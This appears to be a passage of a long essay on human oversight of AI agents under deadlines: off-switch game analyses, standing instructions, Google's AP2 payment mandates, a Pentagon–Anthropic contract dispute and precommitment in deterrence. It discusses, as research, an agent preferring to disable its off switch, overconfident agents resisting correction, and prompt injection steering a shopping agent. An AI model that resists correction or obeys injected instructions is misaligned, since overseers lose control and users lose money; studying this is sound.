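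Advice for building current agents can be simpler than this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says an agent should refer a decision to a human when its confidence is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. This rule leaves out whether a reply can arrive in time. An agent that is 60% sure about cutting the network might well have to refer the decision, but the rule doesn't cover what to do if no reply comes in time. For long tasks, the guide suggests that the agent pause, notify someone and resume once it has approval, which works if the problem can wait. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests using the older transfer-of-control strategies to govern when modern agents act, ask or hand back control. This seems sensible, since those strategies already account for the harm delay can cause.

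### Hurried answers

Suppose the administrator always replies within 60 seconds, but has so little time to think that she is right only with probability q. When cutting the network is right, she approves it with probability q, which contributes 0.6 × q × 10. When it is wrong, she approves it by mistake with probability 1 − q, which contributes 0.4 × (1 − q) × (−8). Asking is therefore worth

6q − 3.2(1 − q) = 9.2q − 3.2

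Asking beats acting at once only if q is greater than 6/9.2, or about 0.65. If her answer is no better than a coin toss, asking is worth 1.4, half as much as acting at once.

A prompt reply can therefore be worse than none. If the agent cuts the network when the principal doesn't reply, and q is 0.6, a reply is worth 2.3 on average and no reply is worth 2.8.

The formula comes from the analysis by Wängberg and colleagues, who let the human err with any probability. They also let the human be right more often when the action is good than when it is bad, which covers an administrator who taps "yes" to every alert. She is right only when cutting is right, so asking her is worth 6 − 3.2 = 2.8, the same as acting without her.

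Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had assumed a more forgiving kind of error, in which H mostly gets the important decisions right. H lets the action proceed with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where a larger β means a more erratic H. With the hospital's numbers, asking is worth about 3.4 if β is 10 and about 2.5 if β is 20, so at some point between the two the agent should stop asking. Their own example of someone whom a machine shouldn't ask is a toddler travelling alone to preschool in a self-driving car. Giving the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible, they write, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler would struggle to recognise a fault.

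Sleep inertia may impair even the important decisions of an adult who has just woken up. Benavoli and colleagues note that people under time pressure may choose at random. They also criticise Wängberg and colleagues for treating an irrational human as someone who tries to get the worst result. That is an odd description of human psychology, but the objection doesn't affect the arithmetic above, because with only two options the wrong choice is also the worst one.

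### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, H knows everything R knows. But the hospital agent has read network logs that the administrator hasn't seen. She may know something the agent doesn't, such as that a ward is full of patients who can't safely go without a monitor. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that in such cases it can be best not to ask, even if the human is perfectly rational and can reply without delay or other loss.

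Their example is a person who wants an assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

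If the assistant always asks, the person can't tell which code it has. The person does best to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, while the person answers as before. The pair then get +3 and −1 from the legacy code and +5 from the modern code on version 2.0, an average of 7/4. Acting alone sometimes does a small harm, but always asking would lose a larger benefit.

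This problem disappears if the assistant can tell the person everything it has seen. Garber and colleagues prove that always asking is then among the best policies, as it is whenever the person already knows everything the assistant knows. A deadline makes it hard to share everything, because the administrator can't read and absorb a full account of the attack in 60 seconds, even if the agent can write one in a moment.

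Giving a person some of the missing information can make asking less attractive. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, a person who could see only the first digit of the version number did best with an assistant that always asked. When the person could see the full number, the best assistant asked about one type of code and ran the other without permission. The extra information raised the pair's average payoff from 1 to 4/3, even though the assistant asked less often. Garber and colleagues warn that the payoffs may not capture everything people care about, and someone may reasonably want an agent to ask even when acting has the higher average payoff.

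### A response one round late

A late answer may still be useful if the same kind of decision will come up again. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) model this repeated choice. In each round, the agent either acts or asks while the human either trusts it or oversees it. They choose simultaneously because people can't always watch an agent in real time. If the agent acts without asking, the human can't override it. Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions on both sides' incentives, if the agent benefits from acting alone more often, the human is no worse off. They present these conditions as a specification for designers, who would have to set penalties and other incentives so that the conditions hold.

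*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds private knowledge on both sides. In the main example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is giving way, but its supervisor can't see this and thinks there is a 30% chance that the plan is dangerous. The plan is worth +430 to her if it is safe and −840 if it isn't, so she values it at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let it go ahead. If she doesn't treat a question from the robot as a warning, asking lowers the payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so the robot doesn't ask, and the shelf collapses.

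Suppose instead that the robot and its supervisor both understand that it asks only when it has seen a danger. When it asks, she can infer that there is a danger, and she stops it. The robot isn't sure how much she minds accidents, but asking is worthwhile if the chance she would want it to stop is above 100/840, or about 0.12.

Tong then makes the supervisor one round late. She decides whether to intervene using what she believed before the question, and the question changes her beliefs only for the next round. The first dangerous action therefore goes ahead, even though the robot asked. Asking in every dangerous round can still be better than never asking, but the required probability rises to 0.12/γ, where γ is the weight of the next round relative to this one, between 0 and 1. The required probability is about 0.13 if γ is 0.9 and about 0.24 if γ is 0.5. If γ is below 0.12, no probability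 is high enough.

If the administrator's answer arrives 19 minutes late, it can't undo the decision to cut the hospital's network, but it can improve the agent's response to the next attack. By the time she answers, she may also face a new choice, such as when to reconnect the wards, and her answer could be in time for that. The agent therefore has good reason to call her even when it can't wait for her answer.

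### When the agent misjudges its own uncertainty

All these calculations need a value for U, and most assume that the human knows it. If the administrator has no settled preference, her hurried answer may be neither right nor wrong. Interruptions also have a downside, which most versions of the off-switch game ignore. Garber and colleagues cite Freedman and Gleave (2022), who show that the main results of the original game depend on feedback having no downside.

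Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another gap in their game, where R can learn about U only from H. If R had another source, it might prefer to disable its off switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. A milder version of this could be reasonable in the hospital, where the agent might learn more in 20 seconds by checking whether the backups are intact than by phoning someone who is asleep.

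The arithmetic's most serious omission is that the agent may misjudge its own uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an agent will be hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a stronger result by Carey, who shows that an agent that starts with mistaken beliefs about the human's values or rationality can resist correction even inside the framework meant to prevent this.

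Suppose the hospital agent is 90% sure that cutting the network is right, but alerts like this one justify it only 30% of the time. There is an 80% chance of a reply in time, and without one the network stays up. The agent values acting at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 8 = 8.2 and asking at 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 = 7.2, so it acts. At the true rate of 30%, acting is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 8 = −2.6 and asking is worth 0.8 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.4.

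A deadline makes too little confidence harmful as well. If asking always brought a perfect reply with no drawbacks, an unnecessary question would do no harm. But suppose the agent is only 50% sure when it should be 95% sure, and the chance of a reply in time is 0.3. It values acting at 1 and asking at 1.5, so it asks. At the correct 95%, acting is worth 9.1 and asking only 2.85, because on most such nights nobody answers and the attack spreads.

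The agent can't discover either mistake by repeating the calculation, because it would start from the same faulty probabilities. Its developers could compare its past confidence with how often it was right, but they would need many comparable alerts, and a single hospital may have had very few real attacks. The chance of a reply at three in the morning is easier to estimate, because the hospital can test it with a drill.

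## Standing instructions: deciding in advance

The administrator needs 20 minutes to think and has only 60 seconds, but she could make the decision weeks earlier and leave the agent a standing instruction. When the attack comes, the agent only has to recognise the conditions she set and carry out her decision, so it no longer matters much whether she would answer the phone.

### The parts of an instruction

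The simplest instruction for the hospital, "if ransomware reaches a second ward, cut the network", consists of a trigger and an action. It needs three more parts before an agent can safely act on it alone. Limits restrict how far the agent may go, for example by keeping the intensive care unit connected. An expiry date keeps the instruction from staying in force after the facts behind it have changed, such as which monitors use the network. The administrator also needs a way to revoke the instruction, which distinguishes it from a precommitment.

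The trigger is hard to write because no sensor detects ransomware directly. A sensor might detect that one program has rewritten 4,000 files in a minute, but some backup software does that too. The administrator has to choose an observable proxy for what she cares about, so the agent may act when she wouldn't want it to, or fail to act when she would. Investors face the same difficulty with stop-loss orders, which they use to instruct a broker to sell once a price falls to a set level. In the flash crash of 2010, some of these orders triggered sales at extremely low prices.

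The right to revoke a standing instruction is less useful than it seems when time is short. The administrator can revoke the instruction at any point until she falls asleep, but she can't do so during the attack. An expiry date protects her even if she has forgotten that the instruction exists.

Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, distinguishes the right to revoke an agent's authority from the power to switch it off. The two can belong to different parties. The hospital's software supplier might be able to shut the agent down, while only the administrator can withdraw its permission to cut the network. Dias Ferreira also argues that when a trigger fires, an agent should weigh the situation, its authority, its uncertainty and the other possible responses before acting. The work is theoretical and includes no experiments, but this advice would probably prevent some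 false alarms. However, it also leaves more of the decision to the agent on the night, so the administrator has decided less in advance.

### If-then plans in people

People also act quickly on decisions they made earlier. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer uses the term "implementation intention" for a plan that ties an action to a specific cue. Someone whose goal is to exercise more might plan, "If I leave work on a Monday, then I will go to the pool." In one of his experiments, students agreed to write a report within 48 hours of Christmas Eve on how they had spent it. About three-quarters of those who had also chosen a time and place to write the report finished it in time, compared with about a third of the others.

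Gollwitzer argues that such plans work because the cue triggers the planned action, so the person doesn't need to deliberate again. Laboratory experiments support this. People who had planned to press a button especially fast when a certain number appeared responded to it faster, even while busy with a second task.

In 2006, Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests and found that if-then plans had an average effect of d = 0.65 on whether people achieved their goals. Here d is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation. If the results follow a bell curve, a d of 0.65 means that the average person with an if-then plan did better than about 74% of people without one. A 2024 analysis of 642 tests found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome.

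These experiments show that people can carry out earlier decisions quickly and reliably, but not that the decisions were good, since the researchers mostly measured whether people followed through. In them, the same person made the plan and carried it out. Someone who plans to swim "when I leave work" knows whether going out to buy a sandwich counts. An AI agent has to work out what the administrator meant from her words and whatever else it has learned about her.

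### Buying concert tickets while the buyer is away

Standing instructions for AI agents already exist in detailed technical form. Google created the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open set of rules that lets AI agents pay for things on people's behalf. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reported that Google contributed the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. Version 0.2, which Google released on 28 April 2026, added a "Human Not Present" mode. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* suggests using this mode to buy limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale.

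AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives a similar example, in which a user asks an agent to buy two tickets to a concert as soon as they become available, close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. The user may be asleep or at work when the sale opens, and the good seats may be gone in minutes. AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out the steps, which in this case would run as follows:

1. The agent drafts two "open mandates". One lists which tickets it may buy and from which sellers, and the other limits the payment. They are "open" because nobody has yet tied them to a particular purchase.
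2. A trusted screen shows the drafts to the user, who approves them with a fingerprint or something similar. The screen's software then signs them cryptographically, so that anyone can detect a later change.
3. The signed mandates include the agent's public key, the half of a pair of cryptographic keys that anyone may see. Only an agent with the matching private key can use them, so a thief who copied the mandates couldn't spend the money.
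4. The user leaves. When the sale opens, the agent fills a cart, and the seller signs a description of exactly what is in it.
5. The agent signs two "closed mandates" for this cart with its private key. Each contains a digital fingerprint of the open mandate it relies on.
6. The user's credential provider, for example a digital wallet, checks the payment against the user's limits and releases a payment token. The seller checks the cart against the list of permitted tickets and sellers. The payment processor checks that the payment belongs to this cart.

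AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the agent itself as a possible attacker, so it bars language models from the trusted screen. Both that screen and every mandate check must run on ordinary, predictable code.

Suppose the agent finds two tickets at $450 each with $60 in fees. The wallet approves the $960 total. At $480 each, the total would be $1,020, and the wallet would reject it even if the user would have paid the extra $20. If only one ticket is left, the seller must also refuse the sale because the quantity doesn't match.

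"Close to the main stage" causes more trouble because the protocol has no constraint for closeness. The user can list the catalogue numbers of acceptable items, but somebody, normally the agent, first has to turn the phrase into a list of seats or price bands. Developers can define new constraints if they also specify how to check them, but a seller whose software doesn't recognise a constraint must treat it as failed.

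| What the user wants | What the user can sign | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Two tickets | A quantity of two from a list of acceptable items | The seats are in different rows |
| Close to the main stage | The catalogue numbers of certain seats or price bands | The agent listed the wrong ones |
| No more than $1,000 | A maximum payment | The agent pays $999 when better seats cost $700 |
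| As soon as they go on sale | A range of dates for the payment | The agent arrives after the best seats have gone |

A seller that can't tell whether a purchase meets the constraints may return an error that brings the user back to approve it in person. This is a sensible fallback for shoes, but it doesn't help with tickets that sell out in four minutes, because the user signed in advance knowing they wouldn't be there to approve the purchase.

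### What the signatures prove

If the user later disputes the $960 charge, the signed records can show that somebody with the user's credentials approved these constraints, that the agent holding the right key made the purchase, and that the purchase met every constraint. This is strong evidence of authorisation. It is somewhat weaker if the company that provides the agent signs on the user's behalf, because the evidence then depends on whether the company obtained the user's consent.

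AP2 goes further and describes the constraints as a way to verify that a purchase matches "the User's intent", but they can only verify that it matches what the user signed. Every check would still pass if the user had approved the list of seats without looking at a seating plan, had assumed that the two seats would be together, or had heard that morning that the friend couldn't come.

The records also don't show what the agent was trying to do, which is what intent alignment is about. AP2 assumes that developers can't prevent prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions for an agent in a web page or message. The signatures would be equally valid whether the agent searched carefully for the best seats or followed a hidden message and bought the worst seats on the list at the highest permitted price. The protocol limits the user's loss to $1,000 in either case, which works well for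 payments because a spending cap holds whatever the agent's motives are. Such a limit is less helpful at the hospital, where the permitted action is itself dangerous.

Version 0.1 of AP2, which Google announced in September 2025, included plans for an "Intent Mandate" that could record the agent's understanding of the request in plain language. That record could include the phrase "close to the main stage", but it would be hard for a shop's software to check. The constraints in version 0.2 are easy to check because they leave out whatever the software can't measure.

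The protocol gives firmer guidance on expiry than on revocation. It recommends that mandates have the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish its task, and those in its sample code last one hour. For revocation, it advises that the shopping agent give users a way to manage their active mandates. But a user who suspects that someone has hijacked the agent would then have to cancel its authority through the agent itself, which is a good reason to keep the lifetime short.

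### Rehearsing a fast decision slowly

A user can picture a concert ticket purchase fairly well in advance, but an event that unfolds faster than anyone can follow is much harder to picture. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes a method for picturing such events in war. Devitt leaves open the contested question of what counts as meaningful human control and asks how a commander could be responsible for an autonomous weapon that acts too fast for anyone to intervene.

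The proposal is based on medical advance directives, in which people state what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. An "advance control directive" would record a commander's decisions about an autonomous system before deployment. It would describe the system and the conditions it may operate in, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for what, and what the system must record for later review.

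The commander would prepare by working through simulations with lawyers, engineers and other specialists. Events that take seconds in reality would run slowly enough for the commander to consider each decision and how likely each outcome is. For slow systems, such as underwater vehicles that spend weeks on patrol, the simulation would run faster than real time to hold the commander's attention. The results would become the trigger conditions and permitted actions in the directive.

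Devitt lists autonomous defence against cyberattacks among the less controversial uses, so the method suits the hospital. The administrator could spend an afternoon replaying a 60-second attack. At second 15, the ransomware is on one ward, and she can ask how many patients there depend on monitors. At second 30, it has reached a second ward, and she can stop the clock and telephone the head nurse. She may discover that she would accept losing the monitors for ten minutes if every ward had an extra nurse, which she might never have realised by writing a rule at her desk.

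Devitt argues that a commander's approval should count for little if the commander lacked the relevant facts. Medical directives carry more legal weight after repeated, well-informed conversations with the patient than after only one. By this standard, an administrator who signs a supplier's template on the day of installation has hardly made a decision.

Opponents can also exploit a directive. Devitt describes a sensor that identifies an enemy truck with 95% confidence when the enemy has set up cardboard cut-outs of wheels to fool it. An intruder who learned the hospital's trigger could imitate ransomware on two wards and get the agent to switch off the monitors, which might otherwise have been difficult for the intruder to do.

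### What happened with living wills

Devitt warns that medical directives themselves have a poor record, citing a 2020 review by the physician Sean Morrison. The best-known evidence comes from SUPPORT, a 1995 study of seriously ill patients in five American teaching hospitals. Its first phase followed 4,301 patients and found that only 47% of physicians knew when their patients wanted to avoid resuscitation.

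The second phase tested a remedy on another 4,804 patients. Physicians in the intervention group received forecasts of each patient's chances of survival and disability, and specially trained nurses talked to patients and families and passed on their wishes. The intervention made no measurable difference to whether physicians knew their patients' wishes about resuscitation, how early they wrote orders against it, how long patients spent in intensive care, or how much pain patients were in.

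That trial tested communication, and living wills were only one part of it. In 1997, Joan Teno and colleagues examined the same patients' written directives. Of the 688 documents they found, only 90 did more than name someone to make decisions or repeat the standard wording of a living will. Just 36 gave specific instructions about life-sustaining treatment, and 22 of those called for withholding it in the patient's actual situation. Care clearly followed the instruction in nine of those 22 cases.

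Doctors therefore never had the chance to obey or disobey most of these documents. Standard living wills typically apply if the patient is "terminally ill" or has "no reasonable hope of recovery", but a patient with heart failure and pneumonia may spend days with a one-in-five chance of recovery. The doctors then have to decide whether the living will applies, which is the judgment the patient had hoped to settle in advance.

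In *Enough* (2004), the psychologist Angela Fagerlin and the law professor Carl Schneider argued that living wills fail. For a living will to work, people must write one, know what they would want in an illness they have never had, and express it clearly. The document must then reach the right doctor, who must understand and follow it. They found evidence of problems at each step, including that fewer than one in five Americans had a living will and that many people changed their minds about treatment within a couple of years. They recommended that most people instead name someone to decide for them, although surrogates often misjudge patients' wishes too.

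They made an exception for patients whose medical situation is plain, whose crisis is close, and whose preferences are strong and specific. Later evidence also supports thorough planning. In an Australian trial that Karen Detering and colleagues published in 2010, trained staff helped elderly hospital patients discuss their wishes, usually with their families present. Among patients who died within six months, wishes were known and followed for 86% of the planning group and 30% of the control group. Only 56 patients died, so these percentages are rough, but the difference is large.

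In reply to the medical evidence, Devitt argues that an autonomous system differs from a human being because designers can restrict what it does, and it won't abandon an agreed plan. An AI agent does avoid some of the problems, since it will have the instruction at hand and can read the whole document in a moment. But the main difficulty with living wills was that most were too vague to apply or described a situation different from the one that arose, and a perfectly obedient agent would have the same trouble with them. Unlike most patients, the hospital can rehearse the attack every few months and rewrite whatever didn't work.

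### Missile defence and the next 20 years

Even a careful author can't foresee every case. The Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, argued publicly over this problem in the winter of 2025–26. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its model for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted permission for any lawful use.

Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported that in early December Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Anthropic's models could stop them. People familiar with the administration's view said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack.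 People familiar with Anthropic's view said the company had offered an exception for missile defence.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* gives a slightly different version, in which the weapon was an intercontinental ballistic missile and the meeting took place in January. A defence official described Amodei's answer as an offer to work it out if the Pentagon called. Anthropic said this account was "patently false" and that every version of its proposed contract had allowed missile defence.

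There is no public recording to settle what Amodei said. If he did suggest a call, it was a poor answer to this question. Michael later put the time available at 90 seconds, and a plan that depends on reaching a company's executives that quickly has the same weakness as one that depends on waking the hospital administrator. An exception written into the contract would make the call unnecessary.

Michael later said on a podcast that Anthropic had indeed offered exceptions, SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reported in March. He said the company offered one when he raised the missile and another when he then raised a swarm of drones. He objected to making exceptions case by case, saying "I can't predict for the next 20 years" what the military might use AI for. An unnamed Pentagon official told Albergotti that it was impossible to "lead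 tactical ops by exception".

Almost all contracts are what economists call incomplete, meaning they don't settle what should happen in every circumstance. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that it therefore matters a great deal who has the right to decide what the contract leaves open. Under a ban with exceptions, any autonomous weapon that nobody had thought of would stay forbidden until Anthropic agreed to it. Michael, who said he needed a partner that wouldn't back out halfway through, had good reason to worry about this. A new threat might arrive before the two sides could negotiate, and even with plenty of time, a supplier that can refuse each new use has a good deal of influence over its customer.

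Anthropic replied that it had asked for only two narrow restrictions, that neither affected anything the military was already doing with Claude, and that it had never objected to a particular operation. Its main argument against fully autonomous weapons was that current AI systems aren't reliable enough for them and would put both soldiers and civilians at risk. On surveillance, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported Amodei's view that existing law doesn't account for what AI makes possible.

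Michael is right that no list can cover 20 years, but this doesn't show that the military needs blanket permission. Many new weapons take years to develop, which leaves time to amend a contract. Only uses that are both unforeseen and urgent have to be covered in advance, and an exception can be broad enough to include many of them. Anthropic's spokesman said the company's proposed wording covered "missile defense and similar uses". The uncertainty also counts against the Pentagon's solution, because nobody can judge now whether unforeseen military uses of AI in 2045 will be safe.

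By early March, Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which cut off its defence work, and President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. Anthropic said it would sue.

### Replacing a list with a standard

"All lawful uses" sets a broad standard instead of listing what is allowed. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow used driving to explain the difference between rules and standards in 1992. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, because lawmakers decide in advance what it forbids. A ban on driving at an "excessive speed" is a standard, because somebody has to work out later what it forbids on a given road in given weather. A standard can cover cases that lawmakers never imagined, but only because it leaves part of the decision until later.

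The law of war contains standards of this kind. For example, an attack is unlawful if the civilian harm a commander expects is excessive compared with the military advantage. Devitt notes that commanders have to assess this for themselves in the circumstances, and that courts ask what a reasonable military commander would have done. Someone therefore has to apply the standard to each attack, and the phrase "all lawful uses" doesn't make that faster.

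In the 90-second scenario, Michael said that a human operator might not be able to tell by eye what they were shooting at. He still considered an automatic response low-risk, because the interception would take place in space and the target would be a missile coming at the United States. His argument is reasonable for that case, but it relies on facts that someone would have to program into the system beforehand. The software might fire only at objects above a certain altitude, on a certain path and at a certain speed, which are the triggers and limits of a standing instruction. Michael said the military was developing procedures that would allow different degrees of autonomy depending on the risk.

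The contract term "all lawful uses" establishes that the government, not its supplier, decides how to use the model. It doesn't determine what the system should do if an object on the radar might be a missile or a satellite launch, so the standing instruction has to cover that.

### An instruction for the hospital

After an afternoon of slow-motion rehearsal, the administrator might sign something like this:

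- **Trigger:** Between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., two separate detection systems report that the same program is encrypting files on at least two wards.
- **Action:** Cut the network, sound an alarm at every nurses' station, and call the administrator.
- **Limits:** Keep the intensive care unit connected unless its own machines are infected. Don't cut the network twice in one night without approval.
- **Expiry:** The instruction lapses after 90 days, or as soon as the hospital changes how its monitors connect.
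- **Revocation:** The administrator or her deputy can cancel it at any time by phone or from a separate control panel.

This is much better than the one-line version. An intruder now has to fool two detection systems, and the alarm gives nurses a chance to reach patients whose monitors have gone dark. With the separate control panel, nobody has to ask a compromised agent to cancel its own authority.

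However, each added condition gives the agent another chance to make a mistake. Suppose it judges each condition correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent. With five conditions, it gets all of them right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵), and with ten, only about 60%. The administrator could add conditions to make the instruction fit her wishes more closely and end up with an agent that follows those wishes less often.

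Now suppose an intruder with a stolen password gets into the server that controls the hospital's infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into patients' veins. The intruder begins raising the maximum doses, one ward after another. The agent can see what is happening and could stop it by cutting the network. But nobody is encrypting files, so the trigger doesn't fire.

The administrator would almost certainly want the agent to act, and she could add pumps to the instruction tomorrow. But so far she has given it permission to cut the network only in a different situation. She may have kept the trigger narrow because she didn't trust the agent with anything else, or she may never have thought about the pumps. The agent can't tell which from the instruction, and it has less than a minute before the next ward's doses change.

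## Precommitment: binding oneself to act or to stop

The administrator's instruction didn't cover the infusion pumps. It could also fail in a case it does cover, because she can revoke it. Suppose ransomware reaches a second ward at three in the morning, and this time the phone wakes her with 40 seconds left. She had spent an afternoon of rehearsal deciding to accept the loss of the heart monitors. Now, half asleep, she hears that they are about to go dark, and within ten seconds she tells the agent not to cut the network.

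If the principal left a standing instruction to cut the network and now tells the agent not to, the agent should obey her, but if she made a precommitment, it cuts the network anyway. When she sleeps through the agent's call, the two have the same effect. She therefore gains from a precommitment only if she might be reachable and choose badly, or if somebody could exploit her power to change her mind. For example, an intruder who can imitate her voice could call the agent and cancel a standing instruction, but not a precommitment, because she can't cancel that herself.

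### Tying oneself to the mast

The political theorist Jon Elster took the standard example of precommitment from Homer in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. When he begs for release, they tighten the ropes, as he had ordered. Elster argues that someone who foresees a lapse of judgment can reasonably restrict their later options, since they may not manage to resist in the moment.

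In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster described how people can bind themselves by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, or building in a delay before they can take it. He also warned that much of what is called self-binding binds other people, as when the framers of a constitution restrict later generations. The administrator's cut-off would also bind the night nurses and the patients, none of whom agreed to it.

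The economist Thomas Schelling was more interested in how binding oneself influences opponents. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he argued that giving up options can strengthen a bargaining position. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so an enemy who hoped to frighten it away may not attack. This works only if the enemy knows about the bridge, whereas a cut-off that protects the administrator from her own grogginess doesn't depend on anyone else knowing about it.

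### Why the best plan may not be the best choice later

Someone may also need to bind a later self who will be awake and rational. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Suppose a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences there. If people build anyway, the government's best choice is to protect them. People can predict this, so they build. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce in advance but not the best to carry out when the time comes.

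A hospital's policy on ransoms has the same structure. In an invented example, criminals attack a hospital that pays once every two years on average, and each attack does 4 units of harm, including the ransom. They attack a hospital that never pays only once every ten years, but each attack does 15 units of harm because recovery takes so much longer. The expected harm per year is:

- If the hospital pays: 0.5 × 4 = 2
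- If it never pays: 0.1 × 15 = 1.5

Refusing to pay is the better policy. But once an attack has happened, paying does 4 units of harm and refusing does 15, so a sensible administrator pays. Criminals who expect this will ignore her announcement that she won't pay.

A law can make the announcement believable, because she can't repeal it during an attack. In July 2025, the British government said it would ban public bodies, including the National Health Service, from paying ransoms. Whether such a ban reduces harm depends on how criminals choose their victims. If they attack any vulnerable computer they find, without checking who owns it, attacks might only fall to one every five years. Refusing would then cause 3 units of harm a year, more than paying would.

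### Retaliation after deterrence has failed

In nuclear deterrence, governments have made their most dangerous commitments to act. A surprise attack could kill a leader before they could order a response, and an enemy who expected this might be more tempted to attack. In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower therefore authorised certain American commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him.

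Such arrangements can go badly wrong in cases that the people who made them didn't think through. In October 1968, President Johnson's advisers reviewed the instructions for responding to an attack if the president died or couldn't be found. Declassified notes show that the instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if only one had attacked. Johnson approved changes that allowed a limited response against one country, and a non-nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack.

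This authority began as a standing instruction that a president could withdraw on any ordinary day. It would have become irrevocable if an attack had killed everyone who could withdraw it.

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for the same situation and began operating it in 1985. The journalist Nicholas Thompson described how it worked in *Wired* in 2009:

1. During a crisis, Soviet leaders could switch the system on.
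2. Sensors then monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear explosion.
3. If they detected one, the system checked whether its communication links to the military's General Staff still worked. If the links worked and no further signs of attack appeared for a while, it shut down.
4. If the links were dead, it gave launch authority to the officers on duty in a deep bunker.
5. Those officers could launch rockets that would fly over the country and transmit firing orders to the surviving missiles.

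According to the journalist David Hoffman in *The Dead Hand* (2009), the Soviets considered making nuclear retaliation fully automatic but kept people in the bunker. A duty officer could therefore still refuse to launch, which made retaliation less certain.

The Soviet government also kept Perimeter secret, which seems to defeat the purpose of a deterrent. Valery Yarynich, an officer who had worked on the system, told Thompson that it was meant partly to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader with only minutes to judge a radar warning might otherwise launch for fear of losing the chance to retaliate. With Perimeter on, the leader could wait to see whether the warning was false, because the missiles could still be fired if it was real. Committing to a response in advance can therefore give someone more time to decide whether it is needed.

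The philosopher Gregory Kavka found a deeper problem with such commitments in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). Suppose that only a sincere intention to retaliate can prevent an attack, and that the intention will very probably work. Forming it then seems right, because it will probably save millions of lives. But if the attack comes anyway, retaliating would kill millions of civilians and save nobody. It would therefore be right to intend to retaliate but wrong to do so.

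A good and rational leader may not even be able to form this intention. Kavka illustrated the difficulty in 1983 with a story about a billionaire who offers someone a million dollars to intend, at midnight, to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay in the morning if the person had the intention at midnight, whether or not they later drink the toxin. By the afternoon, the person will have no reason to drink it. Someone who knows this at midnight can't intend to drink it, however much they want the money.

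The philosopher David Gauthier replied in 1984 that if it is rational to adopt a plan, including the risk of having to carry it out, it is also rational to carry it out. This is hard to accept for nuclear retaliation, because by the time leaders would retaliate, the benefit that justified the plan is gone. Leaders could bluff, and even a small chance of retaliation might deter an enemy, but Kavka's argument concerns cases where a bluff would fail.

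A leader can avoid the psychological difficulty by giving the task to a machine, which can fire without a reason, but the moral difficulty remains because somebody has to decide to switch the machine on.

An agent may be a poor deterrent because it is aligned with its principal. Suppose it keeps track of what its principal currently wants and acts on that. After a nuclear attack, it would hold fire because retaliation no longer served any purpose she had. After a ransomware attack, it would pay because the administrator wanted to. An enemy who understood this wouldn't believe the threat. Ulysses's crew could carry out his orders reliably partly because the wax stopped them from hearing what he wanted later.

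### When the earlier and later selves disagree

Christiano's definition of alignment, "trying to do what H wants", doesn't specify when H has to want it. Ulysses's crew kept him tied to the mast, as he had ordered before hearing the Sirens, even though he wanted to be released while they sang. Most people would say the crew served him well, because the song distorted his judgment as he had predicted and he would be glad of the ropes soon afterward.

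Some people with bipolar disorder want a similar arrangement for their own treatment. Since 2008, Dutch law has allowed patients to sign a directive that asks for treatment during a future episode of illness, even if they object at the time. When Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) surveyed 565 people with the disorder in Britain, 82% supported such directives. Many supporters explained that their thinking becomes distorted when they are ill.

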